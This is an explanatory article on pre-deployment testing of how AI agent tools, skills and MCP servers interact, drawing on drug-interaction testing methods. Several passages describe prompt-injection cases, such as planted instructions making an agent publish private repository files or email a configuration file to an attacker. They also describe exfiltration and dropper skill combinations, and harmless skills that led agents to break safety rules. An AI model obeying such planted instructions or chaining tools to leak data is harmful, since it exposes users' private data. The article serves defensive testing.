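# Testing interactions between AI tools and agents before deployment

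## What an interaction between AI components is

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act, such as by reading files, searching the web, sending email or running code. People build agents from parts that other people wrote, often taken from public registries, and reviewers usually check those parts one at a time. Interaction testing examines what happens when the parts run together, because two parts can each pass a well-designed check and still do damage in combination.

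Much of the work specifically on agents dates from 2026, but computer security researchers were already proving results about versions of the underlying problem in the 1980s.

### The parts and the context they share

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. It has three tools, which are functions it can call to list events, change an event or send an email. The host model is the language model that reads the list of installed tools and decides which to call and with what inputs. A language model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to carry out the calls. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a harness (or scaffold) as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. The harness also manages the agent's memory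 and permissions.

Agents often get tools from an MCP server, a program that provides them through the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability. Much of it is ordinary prose that the host model reads. The last kind of part is a second agent, with its own model and tools, which the first agent can call much as it would call a tool. A component is anything on this list that someone can add to or remove from a system.

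The word "capability" has two meanings here. Under the protocol, a server "declares capabilities", meaning the protocol features it supports, such as tools or prompt templates. In safety testing, a capability is a type of action that a component makes possible, such as reading files or sending data over a network. A server's declaration that it supports tools therefore doesn't show whether any of those tools can delete a database.

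The components interact through the context, the running text that the host model reads before each decision. The agent works in a loop in which the model reads the context and picks a tool, then the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Doshi and colleagues point out that a tool's output can therefore influence all the reasoning that follows it. The model connects the event list to the email tool while it works, without a programmer having to link them, and may make a different connection on the next task.

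Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, describe three ways one skill's output can lead to harm in a later step. In capability flow, the output supplies a target, as when a skill that only searches for files finds the file that another skill then uploads. In trust transfer, the output serves as an endorsement, as when a clean result from a security-review skill makes a risky installation look legitimate. In authorization confusion, the model mistakes a finding, such as "this request appears documented", for formal approval. A list of what each component can do helps identify capability flow but is much less useful for the other two, since a review skill can make the model less careful without giving the system any new capability.

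### Two skills that pass and a pair that fails

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard small example. To prevent data leaks, a company adopts a rule that flags anything that can both read files and send data out over a network. A user has a research assistant skill that only reads files and a helper skill that only sends network requests. The rule clears each skill. The user then installs both in one agent, which can use both skills in the same session. If the rule is applied to the agent, it flags the agent because the agent can both read files and send data out.

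All three checks apply the same rule. They differ only in whether they apply it to a single skill or to the installed set, so a better scanner for single skills would not have helped.

The example assumes a harness that lets the agent use every installed skill in one session. Wang and colleagues call this a worst case and note that sandboxes, permission prompts and lists of approved network addresses can reduce the risk. They found that a scanner flagged 22% of pairs of individually safe skills in a public registry, but human auditors confirmed only about one in five of its pattern matches. A flagged pair leaks data only if someone or something prompts the model to read a private file and send it somewhere.

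A flagged pair is therefore only a possible interaction. An interaction is a change in the system's behaviour, observed in testing, that occurs when components are present together and that their separate effects do not predict. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one tool leads to a harmful outcome in 2% of runs and another does so in 3%. If the two together produce harm in about 5% of runs, both tools are slightly faulty but they do not interact, whereas a rate of 30% would show an interaction. The baseline also matters. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, compliance with a harmful request was highest with no skills installed, so a tester who looked only at the combined run would have wrongly blamed the skills for the harm.

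### Attacks, accidents and lost performance

Some interactions need an attacker, who usually relies on prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents in a public commit or pull request. A developer might reasonably want an agent to read a private repository or to publish a change, but here the injection made the agent publish what it had read. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, reports that data leaks have already occurred in deployments of MCP and agents.

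Other interactions arise in ordinary use, without an attack. In the calendar example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting and emails the colleagues concerned, but the email discloses the appointment, even though every tool worked as designed. Doshi and colleagues constructed this example, so it is not a recorded incident, but it is plausible.

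A test for attacks needs a planted instruction, while a test for accidents needs realistic tasks with accessible sensitive material and nobody trying to cause trouble. An agent could do well on either test and badly on the other. Authorization confusion falls between the two. Xie and colleagues assume an adversary who arranges or exploits the path, but the mechanism needs no explicit attack instruction, and a careless phrase in an honest audit might trigger it.

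Some interactions harm nobody but make the agent worse at its job. Tool-space interference is a loss of task performance caused by adding a tool or agent that is reasonable by itself. For example, an agent may do fine with one search tool but start to pick the wrong one when it has a second with a similar name. A test that looks only for leaks and unauthorized actions will miss this.

Researchers usually measure harmful outcomes with an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the defined harmful outcome occurs. They use this term even when there is no attacker. Xie and colleagues run each of *C* cases *m* times, count the runs that end in harm and divide by *C* × *m*. With 20 cases, 10 runs of each and 30 harmful runs, the rate would be 30/200, or 15%. They count a run only if it has changed the state of the test environment, not if the model merely calls a skill or writes about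 a risky action. The rate for their capability-flow cases rose from nearly zero with isolated skills to as much as 33.6% with combined skills.

The same paper splits the risk of a path into two factors:

risk = (chance that the agent takes the path) × (chance of harm once it has)

A harm rate of 10% could come from a model that takes the path in one run out of ten and does harm every time it takes it, or from one that takes the path in every run and does harm in one out of ten. Better checks on the final action would help in both cases, but the first result also depends on how often the model takes the path, so a new host model could change it even if the skills stayed the same.

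### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) puts the file-reader problem into mathematical form. Each rule in its model lists a set of capabilities and what an agent unlocks by holding all of them. An agent starts with a set *A* of capabilities. Applying the rules repeatedly until they unlock nothing new gives the closure of *A*, written cl(*A*), which contains everything the agent can eventually reach. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

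The theorem states that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. Its proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and one AND rule: u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is not

An agent that holds only u₁ or only u₂ can never apply the rule, because the rule needs both. Two agents that hold one each meet both conditions when they work together. In the example of the two skills, u₁ is reading files, u₂ is sending data and f is leaking files.

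Engineers often draw dependencies of this sort as a graph, with an arrow from u to v when having u is enough to get v. Such a graph cannot show the leak, because the leak requires two conditions together and each arrow represents only one. If two agents together can reach f by following arrows, the route must start at some capability that one of them already held, and that agent could have followed the route alone. So in a graph of single arrows, pooling two safe agents always gives a safe pair. Spera acknowledges that one can add an artificial node that stands for "u₁ and u₂", but that reintroduces the AND rule.

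Checking components two at a time can miss some interactions. It catches the file reader and the sender if it considers their combined capabilities. But if a rule is broken only when three conditions are met, and three components each meet one, every pair passes even though the three together fail.

Real agents only partly meet the theorem's assumptions. It assumes that agents pool everything they hold, that they never lose a capability once they gain it, and that a rule takes effect whenever its conditions are present, although a real host model may refuse to apply the rule or never try it. These assumptions overstate the danger. However, the analysis also depends on someone having written down the rules, so the closure will not contain a danger that nobody listed.

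A three-element counterexample also doesn't show how common such cases are, as it proves only that they are possible. Wang and colleagues make this point about Spera's result, and say that they use it only to settle what the unit of analysis should be. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks contained at least one AND dependency, but most AND dependencies are harmless. In Spera's example of booking a trip, finding the best price requires a flight search, a hotel search and the customer's profile, and nobody would want to forbid that. The figure also depends partly on an automatic labelling rule, which people checked on a tenth of the sample, and the planned replication on two further datasets had not yet produced results. Spera discloses a provisional patent on the methods, which is a reason to want somebody else to do the replication.

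### Whether the result is new

Spera presents the theorem as, to Spera's knowledge, the first formal proof that safety is non-compositional where capabilities have AND dependencies. The general point is decades older. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), McCullough studied noninterference, the requirement that what users with high clearance do must make no difference to what users with low clearance see. Wang and colleagues credit McCullough, whom Spera does not cite, with showing that systems can lose this property when connected.

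*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives a worked example using a closely related requirement, that nothing a low-clearance user sees should let that user rule out any sequence of secret inputs. System A receives and sends some number of secret messages. At an arbitrary moment it sends a public "stop" signal, then publicly outputs "odd" or "even" according to how many secret messages it has handled. This reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because A could always have sent one more secret message of its own, which would have changed the answer from odd to even or the reverse. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

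A and B are each secure alone, but connecting them creates a leak. Once they are connected, the secret messages each one sends go to the other, and A's stop signal goes to B. Both systems count the same shared messages, so their counts must match if no secret message has come in from outside. If one outputs "odd" and the other "even", anyone watching the public outputs can tell that somebody has put in a secret message.

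A second old example shows the limits of Spera's further claim that the failure cannot arise in a graph of pairwise links. In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, written at SRI International in the 1990s, Gong and Qian imagine a company that buys a research organization. In the research organization, Alice may read Bob's files but Bob may not read hers. In the company, Diana, a secretary, may read the files of her boss, Charles. After the merger, somebody lets Charles read Alice's files, which seems natural, and somebody lets Bob read Diana's. Bob can now reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles, even though every link is pairwise and has only one condition. Spera's claim holds in a model where the rules are fixed beforehand and joining two agents only pools what they hold. It fails when joining them adds new links, as installing a component can easily do, for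 instance by giving one agent access to another's mailbox.

Spera acknowledges in the review of related work that the observation is not mathematically new, that it has counterparts in logic programming and in Petri nets (a way of modelling concurrent processes), and that security researchers have studied the combining of privileges for decades. The remaining claim is narrower than the abstract's wording suggests. It is that the paper states the problem precisely for the capability sets of AI agents and finds the smallest case. That claim may well stand, since McCullough's work concerns flows of information and not the reach of capabilities.

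More usefully, the older researchers also looked for properties of single components that survive when the components are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives as long as there is no feedback between the components. Brackin and colleagues describe a stricter property, restrictiveness, under which a secret input may not alter any part of a system's state that governs its later public behaviour. Connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. However, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld later showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that a condition which several practical code-checking tools enforce does not survive when two systems run in parallel.

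Neither guarantee applies to an ordinary agent. Tool results feed back at every step into the model that chooses the next call, and a secret anywhere in the context can change the model's next publicly visible action. Doshi and colleagues propose a separate program that intercepts each tool call and blocks forbidden data flows. Without such a barrier, finding no problems in the individual components is weak evidence about how they behave together, and finding that out requires running them together.

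## How drug interactions are tested, and where the comparison fails

Medicine has a similar problem. Two drugs can each pass trials and still harm a patient who takes both, and there are too many pairs to test them all in people. Regulators therefore expect companies to study a few carefully chosen pairs and use the results to predict how other pairs will interact. Those predictions rely on facts about drugs and the human body, most of which have no good counterpart in AI agents.

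The current international guideline is M12, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry bodies agree on common technical requirements. The council's regulatory members endorsed it on 21 May 2024, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) hosts the text as *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it that August in place of two of its own guidances, according to Heymann's *ICH M12 Drug Interaction Studies Final Guidance* (2024).

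### Precipitant and object

M12 covers interactions in which one drug, the precipitant, changes how much of another drug, the object, is in the body. (Older documents call them the perpetrator and the victim.) The change usually involves enzymes, which break drugs down, or transporters, which carry drugs into and out of cells. A precipitant that inhibits an enzyme raises the object's level, because the body clears the object more slowly. A precipitant that induces the body to make more of the enzyme lowers the object's level. A new drug could play either role, so its maker has to investigate both.

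The antifungal itraconazole inhibits CYP3A, a group of enzymes that breaks down the sedative midazolam. In this pair, itraconazole is the precipitant and midazolam is the object. Researchers understand the pair well enough to use both drugs to test new ones for interactions.

### From the laboratory to advice for patients

Testing starts in the laboratory. The company finds out which enzymes break down its new drug, starting with seven common members of the CYP family. If an enzyme accounts for at least 25% of the drug's elimination, the company generally needs to run a clinical study. The company also tests whether the new drug inhibits each of the seven enzymes, by mixing it with human liver material and a probe drug and measuring how much the probe's breakdown slows. Midazolam is a standard probe for CYP3A. To test whether CYP3A breaks down the new drug, the company can add itraconazole,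 which inhibits CYP3A. If the new drug's breakdown slows, CYP3A is probably responsible for it.

Two numbers then decide whether the company can rule out ordinary, reversible inhibition. One is the inhibition constant, K, which is lower for stronger inhibitors. The other is C, the peak concentration of the drug in patients' blood at the highest recommended dose. Both count only the drug that is free, not bound to protein. The company can exclude the risk if:

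C / K < 0.02

In other words, K has to be more than 50 times the peak concentration. To use invented numbers, suppose the peak is 1 micromole per litre. With a K of 80 the ratio is 0.0125 and the company can stop there, but with a K of 10 the ratio is 0.1 and it has to continue. CYP3A has an extra check, which a drug could fail even after passing the first. The extra check is there because CYP3A is also present in the gut wall, where a swallowed drug can be much more concentrated than in the blood.

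A drug can fail the cut-off without interacting with other drugs. Before running a trial, the company can put its laboratory results into a more detailed model of how the body handles the drug. If the model can't rule out a relevant effect, the next step is a clinical study.

That study normally uses an index drug, one whose behaviour in interactions is predictable and well understood. It aims to find the largest effect the mechanism can produce. To test a new drug as a CYP3A inhibitor, researchers give it to volunteers with midazolam, which is very sensitive to changes in CYP3A. To test a new drug as an object, they give it with itraconazole, a strong inhibitor. They generally give the precipitant at its maximum dose and prefer to have the same people take the object with and without the precipitant. The result is the ratio of the object's exposure with the precipitant to its exposure without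 it, where exposure is the area under the curve of blood concentration over time (AUC).

M12 sorts CYP inhibitors by how far they raise the AUC of a sensitive index drug:

- strong: 5-fold or more
- moderate: at least 2-fold but less than 5-fold
- weak: at least 1.25-fold but less than 2-fold

Itraconazole is a strong inhibitor, so if midazolam alone gives an exposure of 100 units, adding itraconazole raises it to at least 500. The definitions are slightly circular, since a strong inhibitor is one that raises a sensitive drug's exposure at least fivefold, and a sensitive drug is one whose exposure rises that much with a strong inhibitor. In practice, the choice of each index drug is supported by published trials with several other drugs.

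Some drugs are harmless at several times their normal level and others aren't, so a 5-fold rise doesn't by itself show whether a combination is safe. Each object drug therefore has a no-effect boundary, the range within which a change in exposure is too small to call for any action. Companies should preferably derive it from data on how the drug's benefits and harms vary with exposure. Without such data they can use a default, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the exposure ratio to lie between 80% and 125%. In the FDA presentation *ICH M12 Drug Interaction Final Guidance Clinical DDI Assessments*, Reynolds (2024) calls this default typically overly conservative. Itraconazole raises midazolam exposure to 500% or more of its normal level, which is at least four times the default's upper limit.

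The main benefit of index drugs is that one study can answer the question for many untested pairs. If itraconazole has no effect on a new drug's exposure, the company can generally assume that other CYP3A inhibitors, whether strong, moderate or weak, have no effect either. If itraconazole does raise the exposure, the finding also applies to other strong CYP3A inhibitors, such as the antibiotic clarithromycin, but moderate and weak ones may need modelling or another trial.

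The last step is advice on use. Doctors may need to avoid the combination, pause one drug, change a dose, have the patient take the two drugs at different times, monitor the patient or choose a substitute. Reynolds also asks whether doctors and patients can reasonably follow the instructions.

*Future directions in drug-drug interaction evaluations* (Umehara, Harrell and colleagues, 2025; journal issue of February 2026) gives the view of an industry discussion group. The group lists overestimation of risk and the difficulty of interpreting weak effects among the problems of the laboratory stage. Companies have an interest in running fewer trials, but the complaint about overestimation is plausible, since a cut-off with a 50-fold margin is bound to produce false alarms. Whether that's a fault depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed interaction. The group also wants to replace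 rifampin, a standard reference drug for enzyme induction, because of nitrosamine, but finds that the obvious alternatives induce enzymes less strongly and less selectively.

### Do AI components meet the same conditions?

The method depends on four conditions: a drug is a fixed substance, the list of known mechanisms is short, the dose is measurable, and results transfer between drugs that share a mechanism. AI components only partly meet the first condition and meet the other three poorly.

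Midazolam is the same molecule in every trial. A tester can keep a skill constant too by saving an exact copy of its files, although a tool on someone else's server may change without notice. The larger difficulty is that even an unchanged skill can have different effects in different tasks. Xie and colleagues give the example of one skill that indexes files and another that writes reports. The two may be unrelated in one task, while in the next the report uses the file names. They map the links between skills separately for each task because a single map for a whole registry would be wrong for many tasks.

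The list of mechanisms is also much less settled for AI components than for drugs. M12 recommends testing whether a drug inhibits any of seven enzymes and nine transporters, and new drugs don't add enzymes to the human body. For AI components, Wang and colleagues drew up eight capabilities and ten forbidden patterns, and their human audit upheld between 5% and 45% of the hits, depending on the pattern. Xie and colleagues present capability flow, trust transfer and authorization confusion as representative mechanisms and don't claim the list is complete.

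There seems to be at least one more mechanism, in which a skill that explains how to complete a workflow also helps with a harmful request that needs the same procedure. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares agents on the same requests with and without a useful, harmless skill. Of 151 runs that were safe without the skill, 50 became unsafe with it, and in 24 of those the agent broke a safety rule without completing the harmful task. Some of the 50 might have changed on a rerun without the skill, since a model's choices vary, but the rate of completed harmful tasks also rose as the agents' skills evolved.

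Wang and colleagues' control experiment left almost no room for a skill to increase compliance, because the agent complied in 17 of 18 trials without any skills. Compliance was highest in that condition, which only looks at odds with the point above. A tester who wants to know whether a skill weakens refusals needs requests that the agent usually refuses without it.

AI components most clearly fail the dose condition, because a skill is either installed or it isn't. The closest thing to a dose may be how strongly the task pushes the agent towards the harmful path. Xie and colleagues ran their capability-flow tasks in a neutral version, written in ordinary working language, and an explicit version, with instructions to find a target with one skill and act on it with the other. The explicit version is loosely a higher dose, but the difference has no unit of measurement.

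Outcomes are also harder to compare. Each volunteer in a drug trial supplies a measured ratio, but a single agent run either ends in harm or doesn't, so testers need many runs to estimate a rate. Applying the drug categories to those rates would be misleading. In Xie and colleagues' authorization-confusion tests, risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%. That increase of about 1.7-fold would count as weak on the scale for CYP inhibitors, even though it means about 11 more risky approvals in every 100 decisions. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% would count as strong, even though it adds fewer than one per 100. AI testers need their own thresholds, based on how bad the outcome is.

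Drug testing saves the most work when results transfer from one case to another, but the evidence that they do so for AI is discouraging. Wang and colleagues gave three of Anthropic's Claude models a request that involved downloading a program and then running it, a common way to install malware. With Haiku 4.5 as the host model, the agent made the download call in all 39 trials and completed the full chain in 36. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download and Sonnet 4.6 refused altogether, so a test on any one of the models would have given the wrong answer for the other two.

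The host model seems to matter less for trust transfer. Xie and colleagues found attack success rates above 96.5% on four of the five models they tried. Results may therefore carry over between models better for some mechanisms than for others, though four models is a small sample.

A tester could use the most compliant host model available as the equivalent of an index drug. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but a combination that is harmless on that model may not be harmless on others. A harmless result would carry over if models kept the same order of compliance from one kind of harm to the next, much as a strong CYP3A inhibitor remains strong across the drugs that CYP3A breaks down. Wang and colleagues' download trials can't establish that models do this, because they centre on a single popular skill and a direct request.

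### What drug testing leaves out

Comparing AI testing only with the best-understood part of pharmacology would be unfair. M12 excludes pharmacodynamic interactions, in which drugs combine in their effects without changing each other's levels. For example, two medicines that each cause drowsiness can together make a patient dangerously sleepy even though the blood level of each is what it should be. The standard AI example, in which one skill reads files and another sends data, is arguably closer to these excluded interactions than to itraconazole and midazolam, because neither skill makes the other stronger and the harm comes from what they do together.

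M12 also leaves out food effects and changes in stomach acidity. The EMA acknowledges on its web page *ICH M12 on drug interaction studies* that its older guideline covered interactions in the gut more fully, and it has proposed separate guidance to fill the gap.

Even within its scope, M12 is weaker on transporters. They have no index drugs and no strong, moderate and weak classes, largely because the available drugs affect several transporters or enzymes at once. Itraconazole, for example, inhibits two transporters as well as CYP3A. Companies therefore tend to test the new drug with drugs that patients are likely to take alongside it, and they accept that the results are hard to extend to other drugs. This is probably the part of drug testing that AI testers should copy. Since they have no index skill, the reasonable choice is to test the combinations that people will install, starting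 with those where there is some reason to expect trouble.

Patients also vary, a little like host models. Some people inherit a version of an enzyme that doesn't work, so an inhibitor has nothing to slow down. Others take five drugs at once or have a damaged liver. But doctors can test for many of the inherited differences, and M12 sorts patients by them into four groups, from poor to ultra-rapid metabolizers. If an enzyme has a well-defined non-working version, researchers can compare people who have it with everyone else instead of running a trial with a strong inhibitor, since the non-working version and the inhibitor should have similar effects. Developers have no comparable test to find out in advance which group a new host model belongs to.

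AI testers have some advantages over drug researchers, who have to wait for one treatment to leave a volunteer's body before starting the next and may not give a dose they expect to cause injury. Testers can reset an agent to the same starting state, repeat a task hundreds of times and, in a simulation, let the harm happen.

### Five stages for AI components

What carries over from M12 is mainly the order of work, with cheap and broad checks first and expensive, realistic ones later.

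| Stage | What the tester does | Nearest step in drug testing |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists the components and what each can receive, produce and change | Identifying the enzymes and transporters that handle the drug |
| Static screen | Looks for suspect combinations in descriptions and code, without running the agent | Laboratory tests and cut-offs |
| Sandbox runs | Runs components alone and together in a closed test environment | Clinical study with and without the precipitant |
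| Limited release | Follows chosen combinations among a small group of real users | Interaction study inside a larger patient trial |
| Retest | Repeats the relevant stages after a change | Further study when new information appears after approval |

An interaction depends on what passes between components, so an inventory needs more than their names and descriptions. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) proposes recording the data that each skill takes in and gives out, how sensitive those data are, and where they come from. The record also covers the skill's side effects, whether an action needs authorization, and whether data cross a boundary, such as from the user's machine to the internet. Finally, it lists which outputs reach the agent's context or workspace, because only those can pass to another skill through the agent.

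The static screen uses this record to find combinations worth running. Its results deserve less trust than the laboratory results for a drug. A ratio below 0.02 lets a company rule out reversible inhibition of an enzyme, while a clean static screen means only that nothing matched the patterns it was written to detect. *CONTRA* (2026) ran 473 publicly available skills with simulated tools, found at least one instance of harmful behaviour in 75.1% of them, and concluded that existing static analysis was insufficient. One bad run was enough for a skill to count, so the figure isn't the share of ordinary runs that do harm, and the tests covered skills individually. The screen is therefore useful for deciding what to run first, but a clean result doesn't justify skipping a run.

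Sandbox runs compare an isolated arm, which has one component alone, with a combined arm, which has the components together. If the runs show an interaction, the developer has roughly the same choices as a doctor. They can forbid or monitor the combination, restrict one component, or find a substitute. They can also separate the times of use, as a doctor can with drugs, by running two skills in separate sessions so that the output of one never enters the context of the other. This helps only if the agent has no memory or shared files that persist between sessions.

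A simulated tool may not behave like the real one, so some interactions will appear only in use. The drug equivalent of a limited release is the nested study, in which researchers examine interactions as part of a larger trial in patients. They name the combinations they will study beforehand and record what each patient took and when. M12 warns that reanalyzing data from trials designed for another purpose rarely gives an accurate enough answer. The same probably applies to agents. A developer who has no record of which components and versions were active will struggle to explain an incident later.

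Retesting matters less for drugs than for agents because a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while both an agent and the setting it works in can change. Medical software is a closer precedent. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) describes a life cycle for AI medical devices that ends with continued surveillance, because clinical practice and patient populations change around the device.

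## Listing the components and classifying them

The inventory, the first of the five stages, should cover every component, including the host model and any other agents, and record:

- its version, or the test date if it runs on someone else's server
- its publisher
- its permissions, including any accounts it can log in to
- the data it can read
- the places it can write to
- whether outsiders can influence its output

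Each tool on an MCP server needs its own entry. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) counted 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers, or about nine per server. Nine tools can easily include one that reads private files and another that sends messages.

An inventory can easily omit some of the places a component can write to. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, give an example with two tools. One fetches news and keeps its access token, which works like a password, in memory that the agent's tools share. The other syncs the user's preferences by uploading everything in that memory, so it sends the token to a service that has no use for it. The token never passes through the context, so the host model cannot detect the transfer. This link between the tools would not appear in an inventory that listed only files and network addresses.

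The entry on outside influence should record who can write to each place the component reads from, not just a yes or no. When Santra and colleagues scanned 43 real agents, the largest source of false alarms was internal files that the scan treated as possible carriers of planted instructions. In almost every case, only the developers could write to those files, but the same files would be dangerous if an attacker had write access to the machine.

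### Four ways to classify

Wang and colleagues built SkillReact, a measurement framework that sorts skills by eight classes of capability: reading files, writing files, sending data over a network, receiving data over a network, reading environment variables (settings that often include passwords), starting other programs, using credentials and reading system information. A forbidden combination is a short list of these classes. Data exfiltration combines reading files and sending data. A dropper, which can download a program and run it, combines sending data, writing files and starting programs.

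A computer can check such lists in under a millisecond. However, the classes don't cover what the data are or who receives them, and any fixed list will have gaps. Santra and colleagues use 19 properties and also have a language model propose extra ones for each agent. They built working attacks for ten of their findings, two of which they found only through the extra properties.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. These conditions are broad. An email tool is exposed to untrusted content because anyone can send it an email, and loading an image counts as external communication because the request can carry data. A single server can meet all three conditions. For example, GitHub's official server could read issues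 filed by strangers, read private repositories and create pull requests.

Zhao and colleagues sort tools into nearly the same three roles and show how an attack uses them in order. In their example, a user asks an agent for the latest posts about a conference, and one post contains an instruction to read a configuration file and email it to the attacker. An agent that runs without asking for approval can do both with its ordinary tools. Willison thinks such attacks are easy, but Wang and colleagues saw no forbidden tool calls in 27 trials with injected instructions.

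SkillReact also has a pattern called the lethal trifecta, but unlike Willison's, it combines credentials, file reading and network sending. Wang and colleagues leave out untrusted content because they regard it as part of how an attack arrives, not something a skill can do. Any pair that matches their version also matches the shorter data exfiltration pattern, so the trifecta pattern doesn't change which pairs the scanner flags. Because the two definitions differ, trifecta counts from different test reports may not be comparable.

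A tester can also sort tools by their position in a data flow. A source brings data in, a transformer changes the data and passes it on, and a sink has an effect outside the agent. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the summary to a mailing list. The agent has permission for every call, but the email contains salary data that should have stayed inside the company.

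The summarizer matters because a summary of restricted data is still restricted. Jiang and colleagues give each piece of data a budget *B*, the set of sinks it may still reach. When a tool *t* combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the largest budget that anything from tool t may have. If the salary data may go only to the screen, and the web figures may go to the screen or into an email, a summary combining both may go only to the screen. The method relies on someone labelling the tools well, and most attacks get through if the labels are careless.

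"Source" has two meanings in this literature. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines it as a tool call whose output may carry data that an attacker controls. Jiang and colleagues call the salary file a source because its contents are restricted. A tester needs to track both kinds, and Santra and colleagues explain why a single scale can't. Their scale runs from public through internal to secret, and a mixture takes the higher label. If the agent mixes a web page, which counts as public, with a secret file, the result is labeled secret, and the label no longer shows that some of the data came from an untrusted page.

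Doshi and colleagues start with the harm instead of the tools. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. The analyst lists everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then restates each value as a possible loss. For each loss, the analyst looks for behaviour that could cause it and writes a rule to prevent that behaviour.

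In the calendar example, the user values privacy, so the first rule keeps an event's details private from anyone who isn't attending. The user's colleagues value prompt notice, so the second rule requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after changing an event. A list of forbidden combinations would never produce the second rule, because the harm comes from something the agent fails to do.

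The drawback is that someone has to repeat the analysis for each kind of agent, and Doshi and colleagues accept that precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent. They have also checked their rules only in a formal model, not on a working agent.

### Five everyday tools

Suppose an assistant has the five tools below. The harness handles all logins, the summarizer runs on the user's machine, and outsiders can send calendar invitations.

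| Tool | Capability | Lethal trifecta | Data flow | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Reading files | Private data | Source | Confidential text ends up in a message |
| Web page fetcher | Sending data | Untrusted content, external communication | Source and sink | The agent obeys a stranger's instructions |
| Summarizer | None | None | Transformer | A summary keeps a private detail |
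| Calendar lister | Sending data | Private data, untrusted content | Source | Colleagues learn of a medical appointment |
| Email sender | Sending data | External communication | Sink | A message goes to the wrong person |

The calendar lister and the email sender together leaked the appointment, but the capability scheme passes them because both only send data over a network, which matches none of the ten forbidden patterns. The trifecta flags the pair, partly because the calendar accepts outside invitations. If it stopped accepting them, the pair would meet only two of the conditions and pass, even though the leak didn't need an attacker. The data-flow scheme flags the pair either way, because a source feeds a sink. Hazard analysis also flags the pair and identifies which emails are acceptable.

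The schemes disagree in a different way about the file reader and the email sender. The capability and data-flow schemes both flag this pair, but the trifecta flags it only if outsiders can put files where the file reader will find them. All three schemes flag the pair of the file reader and the web page fetcher, but a tester who recorded the fetcher only as a source would miss the data flow. The fetcher is also a sink because the web address it requests can contain stolen data.

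Small details of the set-up can change these results. If the calendar and email tools held their own login details, SkillReact would class both as using credentials. Its pattern for credential theft is using credentials and sending data over a network, so each tool would fail even when checked alone.

On these pairs the data-flow scheme misses the least, but it also flags nearly everything useful, since most tasks move data from a source to a sink. Capabilities or data flows therefore suit a first pass, with hazard analysis saved for the tasks where a leak would matter most.

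### Where the labels come from

The easiest label to get is the publisher's own declaration. MCP has only a few such labels, and they're optional. Doshi and colleagues want to make labels for capability, confidentiality and trust compulsory, although a compulsory label can still be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) reports that 775 of 2,214 servers, or 35%, had at least one tool whose description and code disagreed. Undisclosed side effects made up 24.8% of the disagreements. The rate for individual tools is lower, at 10% to 13% in the earlier work that Santra and colleagues cite, because a server with many tools is counted even if only one has a bad description. The disagreements are concentrated in a fairly small group of servers, which is a good reason to record the publisher.

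A tester can instead search for text patterns in a component's code and instructions, as SkillReact does. This gives the same result every time, but it can credit a component with a capability that the text says it lacks. About 26% of the matches for starting programs and 23% of those for reading environment variables were within 40 characters of a negating word, compared with 2% for network sending. The patterns can also miss capabilities. In one of Wang and colleagues' case studies, a messaging or mail integration has the label for credentials but not the one for network sending, which is hard to believe of a tool that handles messages.

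A language model can read the same material. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabel 50 skills and compared its labels with those from the patterns, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two methods each give a label to 80 of 100 skills and agree on 74 of the 100. If each method had assigned its 80 labels at random, they would have agreed on about 68. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19.

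The mean kappa across the eight capabilities was 0.17, slight agreement on the usual scale. Kappa was 0.50 for network sending but only 0.03, close to chance, for file reading. Kappa can't show which method was wrong, but the human audit suggests that much of the disagreement came from errors in the patterns. The audit upheld only two of the 20 sampled hits for data exfiltration, the pattern that joins file reading to network sending.

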